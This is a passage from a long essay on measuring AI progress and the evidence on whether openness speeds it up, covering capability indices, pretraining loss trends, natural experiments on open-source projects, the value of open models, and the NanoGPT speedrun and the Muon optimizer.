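Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. They put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The difference is small because the test is too easy for both models. Harder benchmarks separate them better, and scores from models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks link the two kinds. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It used no dates, yet it showed the best models improving at a fairly steady 0.55 units a year.

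A single measure of overall capability does not show where models are specialised. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on a benchmark that involved images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

Epoch AI, where Ho works, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the same method but rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. In November 2025, Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied the record, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The best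 score therefore rose by about 20 points in a year, which matches the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Progress on the index has also sped up. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best score rose almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. These models learn to work through a problem at length before answering, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

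The industry's trend can hide differences between companies. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came mostly from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. Even if that is right, the index doesn't show whether Anthropic learned the method from published work, from new employees or through its own research.

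### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast amount of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how developers score these predictions. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then average over all the tokens. The result is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and it is lower for better models. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

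Companies had mostly kept these figures secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although he acknowledged that it gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. The record covers 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's own software that OpenAI had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

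In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

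AI systems that help with research may have caused some of this acceleration. The commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so it had unused research and spare computing power, and could use both at once when it fixed the problem. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

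The measurement may also exaggerate the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If the newer method produces 10% fewer tokens from the same text, each token contains more information, and an equally good model will show a loss about 11% higher. That could hide real progress before 2026. Another objection is that newer models train on more code, and OpenAI tested them on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared losses on code, web pages and other text for 19 open-weight reasoning models, and the choice of text made little difference to his results.

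Pretraining loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's index. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also published Anthropic's loss curve there, and the loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's.

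Ivanov estimated how much progress the loss does not capture. Among the open-weight models, the index score at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight score rose. Conversely, Techkoll reports that METR found no break in the capability index to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that this can improve test scores when the loss barely changes.

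### Why none of these trends can be credited to openness

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency as a residual, by estimating how much progress extra compute explains and attributing the rest to better methods. In the 2012–2023 estimates, compute grew about ten-million-fold and efficiency 22,000-fold, so efficiency makes up 38% of their combined growth on a logarithmic scale. The residual includes the effects of published papers, trade secrets, better data and more careful tuning, as well as any errors in the estimate.

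Google and DeepMind published the two changes that account for 88% of the gain in the results from Gundlach and colleagues. This does not settle the matter in favour of openness, because both changes came from rich companies with a great deal of compute, and another laboratory might have found the same things a year or two later. The value of publishing them depends on how long that would have taken, which cannot be determined from the trend.

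Even an exact trend could miss the effect of sharing, because most of these measures report a growth rate, which sharing need not change in the long run. Suppose efficiency doubles every eight months, and that without sharing each improvement would have reached every developer a year later. Developers would then be 2.8 times less efficient at any given date, but their efficiency would still double every eight months.

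Comparing more open periods with less open ones can mislead too. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training method and data, which it had described in some detail for GPT-3. The capability index began to rise faster about a year later. This does not show that secrecy speeds progress, because spending on compute was also growing rapidly and reinforcement learning had begun to work at scale. Leads also became shorter. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months. Methods may have spread faster, or more companies may have been able to afford to compete.

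These trends also include secret advances, which outsiders can't subtract. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal evidence but redacted most of what they found most informative. It said it meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that sharing those methods would speed up its rivals, but we can't infer from this by how much, or whether Anthropic would have paid to develop them if it had expected to share them.

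## Experiments and natural experiments on openness

Few studies come close to isolating the effect of sharing. In one experiment, researchers randomly chose which programmers could read their rivals' code. Other studies use outside events that changed who had access to a technology or control over it.

### A contest with and without sharing

For *Open disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete for prizes. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program to identify the gene segments that made up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. An automated test scored every entry on accuracy and speed. The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries, and 44% were professionals while the rest were students.

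Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the contestants by skill, took them three at a time, and randomly assigned one to each of three groups. In the open group, everyone could read each entry's code as soon as its author submitted it. In the closed group, contestants could see one another's scores but not one another's code. The mixed group followed the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second.

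| Result | Closed group | Mixed group | Open group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted an entry | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Entries | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th-percentile final score | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

People in the open group did less work. Fewer of them submitted anything, and those who did reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 in the closed group. If contestants who skipped the survey worked about as long as those who answered it, the open group spent roughly 330 hours in total and the closed group 650. Yet the open group's best program scored far higher. This fits the earlier example of the ten teams, in which sharing could still help despite a large fall in effort.

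In the open group, 30 of the 33 people who submitted entries looked at other people's code, about 34 times each and mostly in the first week. Their scores then tended to rise together, close to the best score so far. In the closed group, individual scores rose and fell with little connection to one another. But sharing did not help everyone, since the median score was slightly lower in the open group.

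To compare the approaches each group tried, three experts identified ten basic techniques and recorded which combination each entry used. The open group tried 30% fewer combinations than the closed group, but it also submitted 69% fewer entries, so lower effort could explain the difference. Two entries picked at random used the same combination about 15% of the time in the open group and 10% in the closed group, which is better evidence of convergence.

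Convergence did no visible harm in this contest because the open group settled on approaches that could score well. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that on other problems, sharing early results could lock everyone into a poor approach. They think the trade-off of less effort and variety for more reuse applies elsewhere, but they don't claim that openness generally produces better solutions.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one group under each set of rules. People within a group influenced one another, so one strong early entry could have improved the whole open group's results. This is less likely because the mixed group fell between the other two on most measures. Boudreau and Lakhani report the gap in participation, 46 to 33, as statistically significant, but on a simple test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

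The groups also split their prize money differently. Each had $1,000 a week, which in the closed group went to the five best entries. In the open group, half went to the five best entries and half to the people whose code those winners said they had used. Halving the prizes for winning may therefore have caused some of the fall in effort. Still, the organizers of any open contest have to decide how to reward people whose work others improve.

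### Finished tools and unfinished work

Natural experiments in biology have tested how access to finished research materials affects later work. Around 2000, the company Celera sequenced some human genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and restricted their use by contract until the public project had sequenced them too. The economist Heidi Williams found that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on the genes by about 20% to 30%. Fiona Murray and colleagues studied agreements from the late 1990s that gave academics easier access to certain genetically engineered mice. Research using the mice increased and explored more varied questions.

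In TopCoder's open group, by contrast, access was associated with less variety. One likely reason is that the contestants all had the same goal and could see who was winning, whereas a laboratory mouse can be the starting point for many different projects. The difference supports the theoretical argument that sharing a finished component is less likely to make people converge on one approach than sharing a first promising result. The evidence is only suggestive, because a two-week contest differs from a scientific career in many other ways.

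Open source projects share both finished and unfinished work. People use NumPy releases for unrelated purposes, and other developers can see unfinished work in the project's pull requests.

### A change of control without a change of access

Meta announced PyTorch's move to the Linux Foundation in September 2022. The licence stayed the same, but Meta now shared control over the project's direction with a board that included Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

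In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) used this handover to study control rights separately from access rights. They collected the public records of 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. Of these, 1,402 worked for Meta, 569 worked for other companies, and most of the rest had no known employer. They recorded whether each person made at least one commit in each month.

The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another that the event should have affected less. Contributors from outside companies were active in an average of 11.2% of months before the handover and 15.0% in the year after the announcement, a rise of 3.9 percentage points. For contributors without a known company, the average rose 0.8 points, from 3.6% to 4.4%. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an estimated effect of 3.1 points.

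Yue and Nagle describe the outside companies' rise as about 25%, but they divide it by the later level of activity. Divided by the earlier level, it is about 35%. The 3.1-point estimate has a standard error of 2.0 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Participation rose by a similar amount in the six months before the announcement, when some companies had already heard about the plan privately, and that rise is less likely to be due to chance.

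The lasting increase came entirely from chip makers, whose contributors were active in about 10% of months before the handover and 20% afterwards. For cloud providers and companies that build applications with PyTorch, the figure fell from 12.0% to 10.7%.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chip makers might have increased their work on all AI software around this time. To check, Yue and Nagle looked at outside companies' contributions to TensorFlow, Google's rival framework, which had no such change of control. Chip makers' participation relative to other outside firms rose by 11.6 points on PyTorch but only 1.8 points on TensorFlow. The 9.8-point difference is hard to attribute to a general boom in AI.

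The TensorFlow comparison cannot rule out causes specific to PyTorch. In 2023, for example, PyTorch released the compiler that lets chip makers run existing models through Triton, which gave them a new reason to contribute. That may have helped sustain the increase, but the increase began in 2022.

### Why chip makers responded

Hold-up explains why chip makers reacted and application developers did not. A chip maker has to write code that connects PyTorch to its own hardware, and that code is of little use if PyTorch stops supporting it. Suppose the work costs $10 million and would bring in $13 million from extra chip sales. If the company sees a 30% chance that Meta will drop support before it earns anything, its expected return is $9.1 million, less than the cost, so it doesn't write the code. If shared control cuts that chance to 10%, the expected return rises to $11.7 million and the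 work is worthwhile.

An application developer faces less risk because its programs use commands that all PyTorch users share. Meta would have had little reason to remove those commands, and even if it had, the licence would have let the developer keep using an older version.

Nvidia's behaviour also fits this explanation. It was the only major chip maker that did not contribute more after the handover. It had worked on PyTorch for years, and so many people used its chips that Meta could hardly have stopped supporting them. Board seats do not seem to explain the increase, which came mainly from chip makers outside the original board. Microsoft and Amazon had seats on that board but did not contribute more.

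Despite the chip makers' response, the project gained little overall. Meta's participation rose for a few months around the handover and then fell sharply. Meta had written more than 70% of the commits, so small changes in its effort had a large effect on the total. At a 70% share, a 10% cut by Meta would require everyone else to contribute 23% more to offset it.

Yue and Nagle had predicted that Meta would do less, since a company has less reason to invest in a project it no longer controls. But Meta chose the date of the handover and may already have been planning to cut back. It also announced about 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, which could have reduced its work on PyTorch regardless of the handover. Outside firms tended to do less in the parts of the code where Meta did less, so chip makers did not simply take over the work Meta had dropped.

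Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, which has an interest in showing that such handovers succeed, though the finding that the project gained little overall does not serve that interest. Commits measure activity rather than how fast PyTorch improved, but support for more kinds of chips does benefit users who want an alternative to Nvidia.

### When a company joins an open project

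Companies can also change a project by joining it. Volunteers might then leave, either because they feel less needed or because they don't want to work for a company's benefit. In December 2018 Microsoft unexpectedly announced that it would rebuild its Edge browser on Chromium, the open source software behind Google's Chrome. To test whether volunteers leave in such cases, Haese and Peukert (2026), in *Open at the Core*, compared Chromium with other open browser projects before and after the announcement.

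Volunteers did not leave in large numbers. Contributions from developers outside Google and Microsoft rose by 6%, partly because people who had worked on Microsoft's other open projects followed the company to Chromium. The number of people reporting security flaws in Edge rose by 271%, although some of the increase may reflect faults in the newly rebuilt browser. Many of those reports can also help users of other browsers that share the code.

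Microsoft gained the most. The average time between Edge releases fell from 203 days to 53, and the browser caught up with Chrome in the number of features it supported. Its market share rose by four percentage points, though the new version loaded pages more slowly. Total contributions to Chromium followed roughly the same trend as contributions to rival projects, except for a brief surge while Microsoft built the first version.

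So Microsoft caught up with the best browsers faster, but it is less clear that the best browsers improved faster. Variety also declined, because Microsoft's engineers abandoned most of the features they had developed and Chromium replaced one more independent browser technology. As in the TopCoder contest, developers gained by building on the leading solution but explored fewer alternatives.

Haese and Peukert then studied 13,740 open source AI projects on GitHub. They found that outside contributions increased after a company joined a project and, according to a summary of their research, stayed higher over the following year. Contributions from the project's owner also increased. The sample is much larger than one browser, but it is weaker evidence that company involvement caused the increase. Companies have good reason to join projects that are already becoming popular, and those projects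 would probably have attracted more contributors anyway.

### New research and new companies

Releasing an AI model gives researchers something they could not easily build themselves. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA language model to researchers under a non-commercial licence. To measure the effect, Habibi compared the GitHub activity of about 6,400 people who had worked on language-model papers with that of about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects unrelated to AI.

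The language-model researchers' activity dipped in the week of the release, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, and then climbed for several weeks. It rose by 40% to 140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and time span. Public code changes rose clearly only among academics, possibly because company researchers had access to other strong models or did their new work in private.

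The large percentages can mislead because Habibi's main method gives every researcher equal weight. If one person goes from one contribution a week to three (up 200%) and another goes from 50 to 40 (down 20%), the average change is a 90% increase, even though their combined output has fallen from 51 to 43. A separate estimate from raw counts showed an increase of about 0.8 contributions per researcher per week.

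A more serious problem is that interest in language models was growing rapidly at the time, and programmers on unrelated projects are a poor guide to what language-model researchers would have done without LLaMA. The researchers' activity was already rising before LLaMA's release, and GPT-4 came out less than three weeks after it, though an analysis that ends before GPT-4's release still shows an increase. Habibi also had no record of who used LLaMA, and acknowledges that these limits rule out strong claims about cause.

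Replacing a weak open model with a better one gives researchers a one-time improvement. If the effect is real and the better model also draws in more research, further gains may follow. But GitHub activity measures research effort, and the extra work may have produced little that was new.

Nataliya Wright, Nagle and Shane Greenstein found that when a country's programmers contributed more on GitHub, more technology companies started there the following year. They used statistical methods to separate this effect from the general growth of the country's technology industry, but comparisons between countries are always vulnerable to unmeasured causes. Other research links open source activity to start-ups' success in raising money, but capable founders may be better at both.

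Changes in legal risk provide a better test, because start-ups do not choose them. In the mid-2000s IBM promised not to enforce patents against open source developers. According to research that Haese and Peukert cite, more start-ups then released products based on open source software. Open source development fell substantially after widely publicised copyright lawsuits. Both results suggest that secure access rights encourage people to build on shared code.

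### What open software and models are worth to users

The best-known figures on open source are estimates of its value. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Nagle and Yanuo Zhou put it at $8.8 trillion. They used data on the open source packages that companies use in their products and websites. They estimated how much programmer time it would take to rewrite each package, based on the amount of code in it, and multiplied that time by wages.

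Writing every package once would cost only $4.15 billion. To get $8.8 trillion, Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that every company would have to write its own version of each package it uses. If a package costs $1 million to write and 2,000 companies use it, it adds $1 million to the $4.15 billion estimate and $2 billion to the $8.8 trillion estimate. Many companies would instead buy a shared commercial substitute or do without, so $8.8 trillion is probably well above what companies would spend.

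*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimated how much users could save by switching from closed to open AI models. The data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. In mid-2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and earned about 96% of the revenue.

For each closed model in each week, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% on a test of advanced science questions and cost $2.00 per million input tokens, while Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored 75% and cost $0.18.

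Switching in every such case would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and how Nagle and Yue chose the replacement. They applied the median, 70.6%, to an estimate that customers would spend $35.1 billion on this kind of access to language models in 2025, which gives a saving of $24.8 billion a year.

Nobody had made that saving. Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models disappeared and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would pay an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This is a better measure of the value that open models were already providing, and it is at most a twentieth of the larger estimate.

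The $24.8 billion figure also depends on the assumption that customers care only about price and benchmark scores. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) lists other reasons to stay with a closed model, such as the work of switching, contractual assurances and unease about Chinese models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that no single model was best for every use. A customer who pays more for a model that writes better code is not necessarily wasting money, even if a cheaper one does better on science questions.

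OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less, and its customers may not be typical. Their habits have also changed. In 2026 the investor Tunguz reported that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classified as open or closed, so users may since have made some of the savings that Nagle and Yue described.

Even an accurate estimate of value to users would not measure how quickly a technology improves. A library that nobody has changed for ten years may still save thousands of companies the cost of writing their own, so it would add a great deal to the $8.8 trillion without contributing any recent progress. But a new training method may be an important advance before many people have used it.

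Savings can even conflict with progress. If customers had saved $24.8 billion out of $35.1 billion, the developers of closed models would have lost much of the revenue that helps pay for their research. Customers might have spent some of the savings on their own research, but the estimate does not cover how they would use the money. Nagle and Yue also leave out what others learn from open models and the new models they build from them, which are the benefits most likely to speed progress.

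Developers also need a reason to keep releasing models. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate the costs and benefits of openness to model developers. They found that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, and concluded that developers must be counting on later gains. That conclusion assumes that the developers judged their own interests correctly. If the later gains don't arrive, some may stop releasing their models, however much users save.

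## Shared data, code and leaderboards in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have competed on public leaderboards for decades. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) credits AI's rapid progress to three practices that matured together in the 2010s: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and competing on public challenges that score every entry the same way.

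Donoho calls the combination of shared data, shared code and leaderboards frictionless reproducibility. A researcher who hears of a new result can download the code and data, repeat the experiment within minutes, change one part and see whether the score improves. Under older standards, papers often left out steps done by hand, so anyone repeating the work ran into gaps, and experienced researchers learned to distrust other groups' results.

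### Fields that lack one of the three

Donoho argues that progress is slower in fields with only two of the practices:

| Missing practice | What researchers cannot do | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Test methods on the same dataset | Clinical research on private patient records |
| Shared code | Build on the winning method | Netflix's $1 million contest |
| Scored challenge | Agree on a task and a number to improve | Open-ended data analysis |

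He gives no measured rates of progress for these fields, and the Netflix contest only partly fits his argument. In 2006 Netflix offered the prize for predicting film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. The best team reached 8.4% in the first year and needed almost two more years to pass 10%. Contestants improved quickly without sharing code, at least while easy gains remained. They did share some ideas, because Netflix required the winners of its yearly progress prizes to describe their methods.

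The TopCoder experiment is better evidence about the effect of sharing code. Its closed group had shared data and public scores, much like Netflix's contestants. Its open group also shared code and produced a much better program.

### Could other methods have replaced deep learning?

Donoho also thinks the same three practices would have produced many striking gains with other methods if neural networks had not taken off in 2012 or the Transformer had not appeared in 2017. He notes that earlier challenges took older techniques from poor results to human-level performance on faces, fingerprints and speech. He also cites later work in which a different, more efficient design matched AlexNet, the network Krizhevsky's team used to win the 2012 ImageNet contest.

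Shared data and a common score do not seem to fully explain the progress on ImageNet. The contest's organisers provided both from 2010, when the best error rate was 28%. The best rate fell to 26% in 2011 and then to about 15% in 2012 with AlexNet, when the best entry by another team was still at 26%. By 2015 neural networks had reached less than 4%. Krizhevsky's release of the AlexNet code probably helped others catch up, but the other methods in the contest showed no similar improvement.

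Matching AlexNet years later is also less impressive than continuing to improve with scale. If other methods fell further behind as training runs grew, as LSTMs did, the choice of method mattered a lot.

In Donoho's imagined history, the alternative methods also receive the same investment that deep learning did, including thousands of highly paid researchers and billions of dollars of computing. So even if he is right that deep learning was replaceable, money may have been as necessary as sharing.

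### Growth in compute

An alternative explanation for AI's rapid progress is that companies used far more computing power. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods accounted for only 38% of the combined growth in compute and efficiency from 2012 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Sharing could have produced at most part of that 38%, though it may also have encouraged companies to invest in more compute.

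Donoho calls this approach "brutal scaling" and its success a lucky bet. He points out that performance improves very slowly as models and datasets grow. If error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, 100 times as much compute cuts the error by only 21%. In 2023 he predicted that training costs could not rise another hundredfold or thousandfold in the next decade, and that open researchers would narrow the gap with secretive companies.

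Spending has kept growing quickly since then, as Nvidia's revenue shows, and companies that keep their methods secret still make the models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. Donoho's prediction covers a decade, so it could still come true, but scaling has lasted longer than his article suggested.

The effects of sharing and compute are also hard to separate because each makes the other more valuable. A company with a lot of compute would have gained less from it if Google had not published the Transformer.

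In protein-structure prediction, a private company made the largest single advance, using shared data and a public contest. Researchers had competed in the contest, called CASP, since 1994 and made gradual progress before DeepMind won by a wide margin with its AlphaFold system. Donoho attributes the win to overwhelming computing resources, but DeepMind said it trained the final version on 128 TPU cores for a few weeks, which was modest for a large AI company. AlphaFold also relied on a public database of protein structures that biologists had built up over decades.

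### Overfitting, incentives and narrow contests

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published Donoho's article with 16 discussions. Gelman's *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* lists them by title. Lorena Barba wrote that the path to frictionless reproducibility "is still under construction", Juliana Freire asked whether frictionless reproducibility could spread beyond machine learning, and Peter Rousseeuw considered an alternate history for the field.

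The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that Donoho's three practices help, but thought he claimed too much for them. In *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning* (2024), he writes that researchers can be entirely open and still do bad science. He had also heard computer scientists complain that much prominent work in their field could not be reproduced. His explanation is that laboratories have to present every paper as a breakthrough, so they tune a method to one problem and leave out some of the details. If that is common, machine learning has advanced quickly despite considerable obstacles to reproducing its results.

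Gelman adds that each practice conflicts with other interests. Open data can violate privacy, open code can hurt a business, and contests are narrow. A reader of his blog gave the example of Kaggle, a company that hosts data contests, where some sponsors hide what the data mean and label the columns Var1 to Var400. Contestants can still improve their scores, but they learn little about the subject.

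Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist whose comments Gelman republished, worried that methods might be overfitting to standard benchmarks. This happens when thousands of researchers try variations of their methods on the same test and keep whatever scores best, including changes that succeed by luck. Hullman had recently seen a chart in which one measure of models' resistance to deliberate manipulation had barely improved in seven or eight years.

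Benjamin Recht, another of the 16 discussants, had already tested for overfitting. In 2019 he and three colleagues collected new images by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, apparently because these were slightly harder. However, models that did better than others on the old test led by even more on the new one, so years of competition had produced real progress. This is good evidence about image recognition, but it cannot show that gains on a benchmark carry over to a different task.

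Easy sharing can also narrow what people try, as theory predicts. Donoho describes how the software package Seurat spread through research on single-cell genetics. Rival tools existed, but Seurat was the easiest to run, and a collaborator soon told him that nobody would take results seriously without it. He thinks older methods based on decision trees often make more sense than deep learning for ordinary tables of data, and he suspects that researchers neglect them partly because the shared code for deep learning is more polished.

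### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that has all three of Donoho's practices and holds the hardware fixed, so larger computers cannot explain its progress. Contestants train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 3.8%.

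The target loss of 3.28 comes from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. His 124-million-parameter model took 45 minutes to reach it. Contestants train and test on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They may change almost anything in the training code, but they must use the same data and submit enough runs to show that their average loss meets the target. Every record-setter publishes the code, and the next contestant starts from it.

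In April 2026 METR published an analysis of the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by the end of March. These records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR's analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to classify each record by where its main idea came from.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | Flash Attention 3, a faster way to run part of the model | 6.7× |
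| Adapted, with significant changes | Links between early and late layers, from a design for image models | 3.0× |
| Invented in the contest | Muon, an optimizer | 1.6× |

These factors multiply because each improvement shortens the time that remains after the others. Imported ideas alone would cut the time from 45 minutes to 6.7. Adding the adapted ideas would cut it to 2.2 minutes, and adding the invented ones would cut it to 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for a little over half of the total gain, adapted ideas for about a third and invented ideas for about a seventh.

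METR also rated how deep each idea was. Changes it rated shallow or moderate produced about a 21-fold speed-up out of the total 31-fold, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for everything deeper. One contestant cut the time by 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a new tool from PyTorch's developers. The switch took the contestant little work, but building the tool had taken its developers a great deal. Much of the speed-up therefore came from the contest quickly collecting and combining work that others had already done.

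### Catching up first, inventing later

The mix of ideas changed over time. METR counts only one invention among the first 20 records, set by January 2025, but a third of the next 57 were inventions. Early contestants mostly changed the model's architecture. Later ones worked on attention (the part of the model that relates words to one another) and on dividing the computation among processors, and then increasingly on optimizers and low-level code.

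Progress slowed as contestants ran out of published ideas to import. The first 20 records made training about 15 times as fast in eight months, and the next 57 roughly doubled the speed again in 14 months. Each new idea gained much less, even though attempts became cheaper. At $3.44 an hour for each processor, a typical price in 2024, one attempt cost about $21 at the start and 66 cents by March 2026, without counting setup time. Contestants could therefore afford about 31 times as many attempts for the same money.

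The 31-fold gain also exaggerates the underlying rate of progress. It amounts to 6.5-fold a year over 22 months, but the contest began with an architecture from 2019, so contestants were partly catching up on several years of research. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of Gundlach's team, spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. It also finds that nearly all the saving came from needing fewer arithmetic operations. Running the same operations faster on the hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

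The contest attracted people who would otherwise have had little chance to contribute. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a series of improvements from 2025, most of them devised by its author, who did not work in AI and had been studying language models in spare time for six months. With no colleagues in the field, the author learned mainly from the speedrun's timings and the discussions around them. This supports Donoho's claim that frictionless reproducibility increases the number of useful contributors. But the author considered most of the improvements fairly superficial and assumed that large companies were well ahead.

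### How Muon works

Muon is the contest's most influential invention. Like other optimizers, it adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of text. Most of those parameters are in large matrices. In its simplest form, Muon updates each matrix in four steps:

1. The training program calculates the gradient G, a matrix showing how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly.
2. Muon adds G to a fading total of past gradients, M ← 0.95M + G. This total, called the momentum, smooths out differences between batches.
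3. Muon scales M down to an overall size of 1, calls the result X, and applies X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X five times, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.
4. It subtracts a small multiple of X from the parameters.

Step 3 distinguishes Muon from simpler optimizers. Any matrix is a sum of independent patterns of change, each with its own strength. In a typical update, a few patterns are very strong and the rest are weak. The formula keeps the patterns but changes each strength s to a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵. Suppose an update has two patterns with strengths of 0.995 and 0.1. Applying the formula five times takes the weaker one from 0.1 to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. The stronger one ends at 0.70, so the two patterns now have almost the same influence.

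Jordan and his colleagues suggested that this helps because some weak patterns matter for learning, but ordinary updates give them very little weight. The final strengths vary somewhat around 1, but making them exactly equal did not improve the models.

The method also adds little computation to training. For a matrix with n rows and m columns, where m is the smaller number, five rounds of step 3 take at most 30nm² operations. Training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes about 6nmB operations, so the method increases computation by at most 5m/B. With m = 768 and about 524,000 tokens in a batch, that is 0.7%. Graphics processors run the matrix multiplications involved very quickly, whereas calculating the patterns and their strengths directly would be slow.

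Muon cut the speedrun record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024. Other contestants then improved Muon by processing several matrices at once, calculating only half of a symmetric matrix, and replacing the formula in step 3 with a more accurate one. Muon was not entirely new, since an earlier optimizer called Shampoo makes a similar update if its running averages are removed. Jordan later joined OpenAI, which fits Lerner and Tirole's theory that public work can lead to a better job.

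### From the contest to Kimi K2

The developers of two large Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model. Moonshot's researchers first had to modify Muon by adding weight decay, which stops parameters from growing too large, and adjusting the size of updates for matrices of different shapes. In larger runs, the scores that the model uses to relate words to one another sometimes grew out of control, so for Kimi K2 Moonshot added a rule that shrinks the matrices responsible whenever a score passes a limit.

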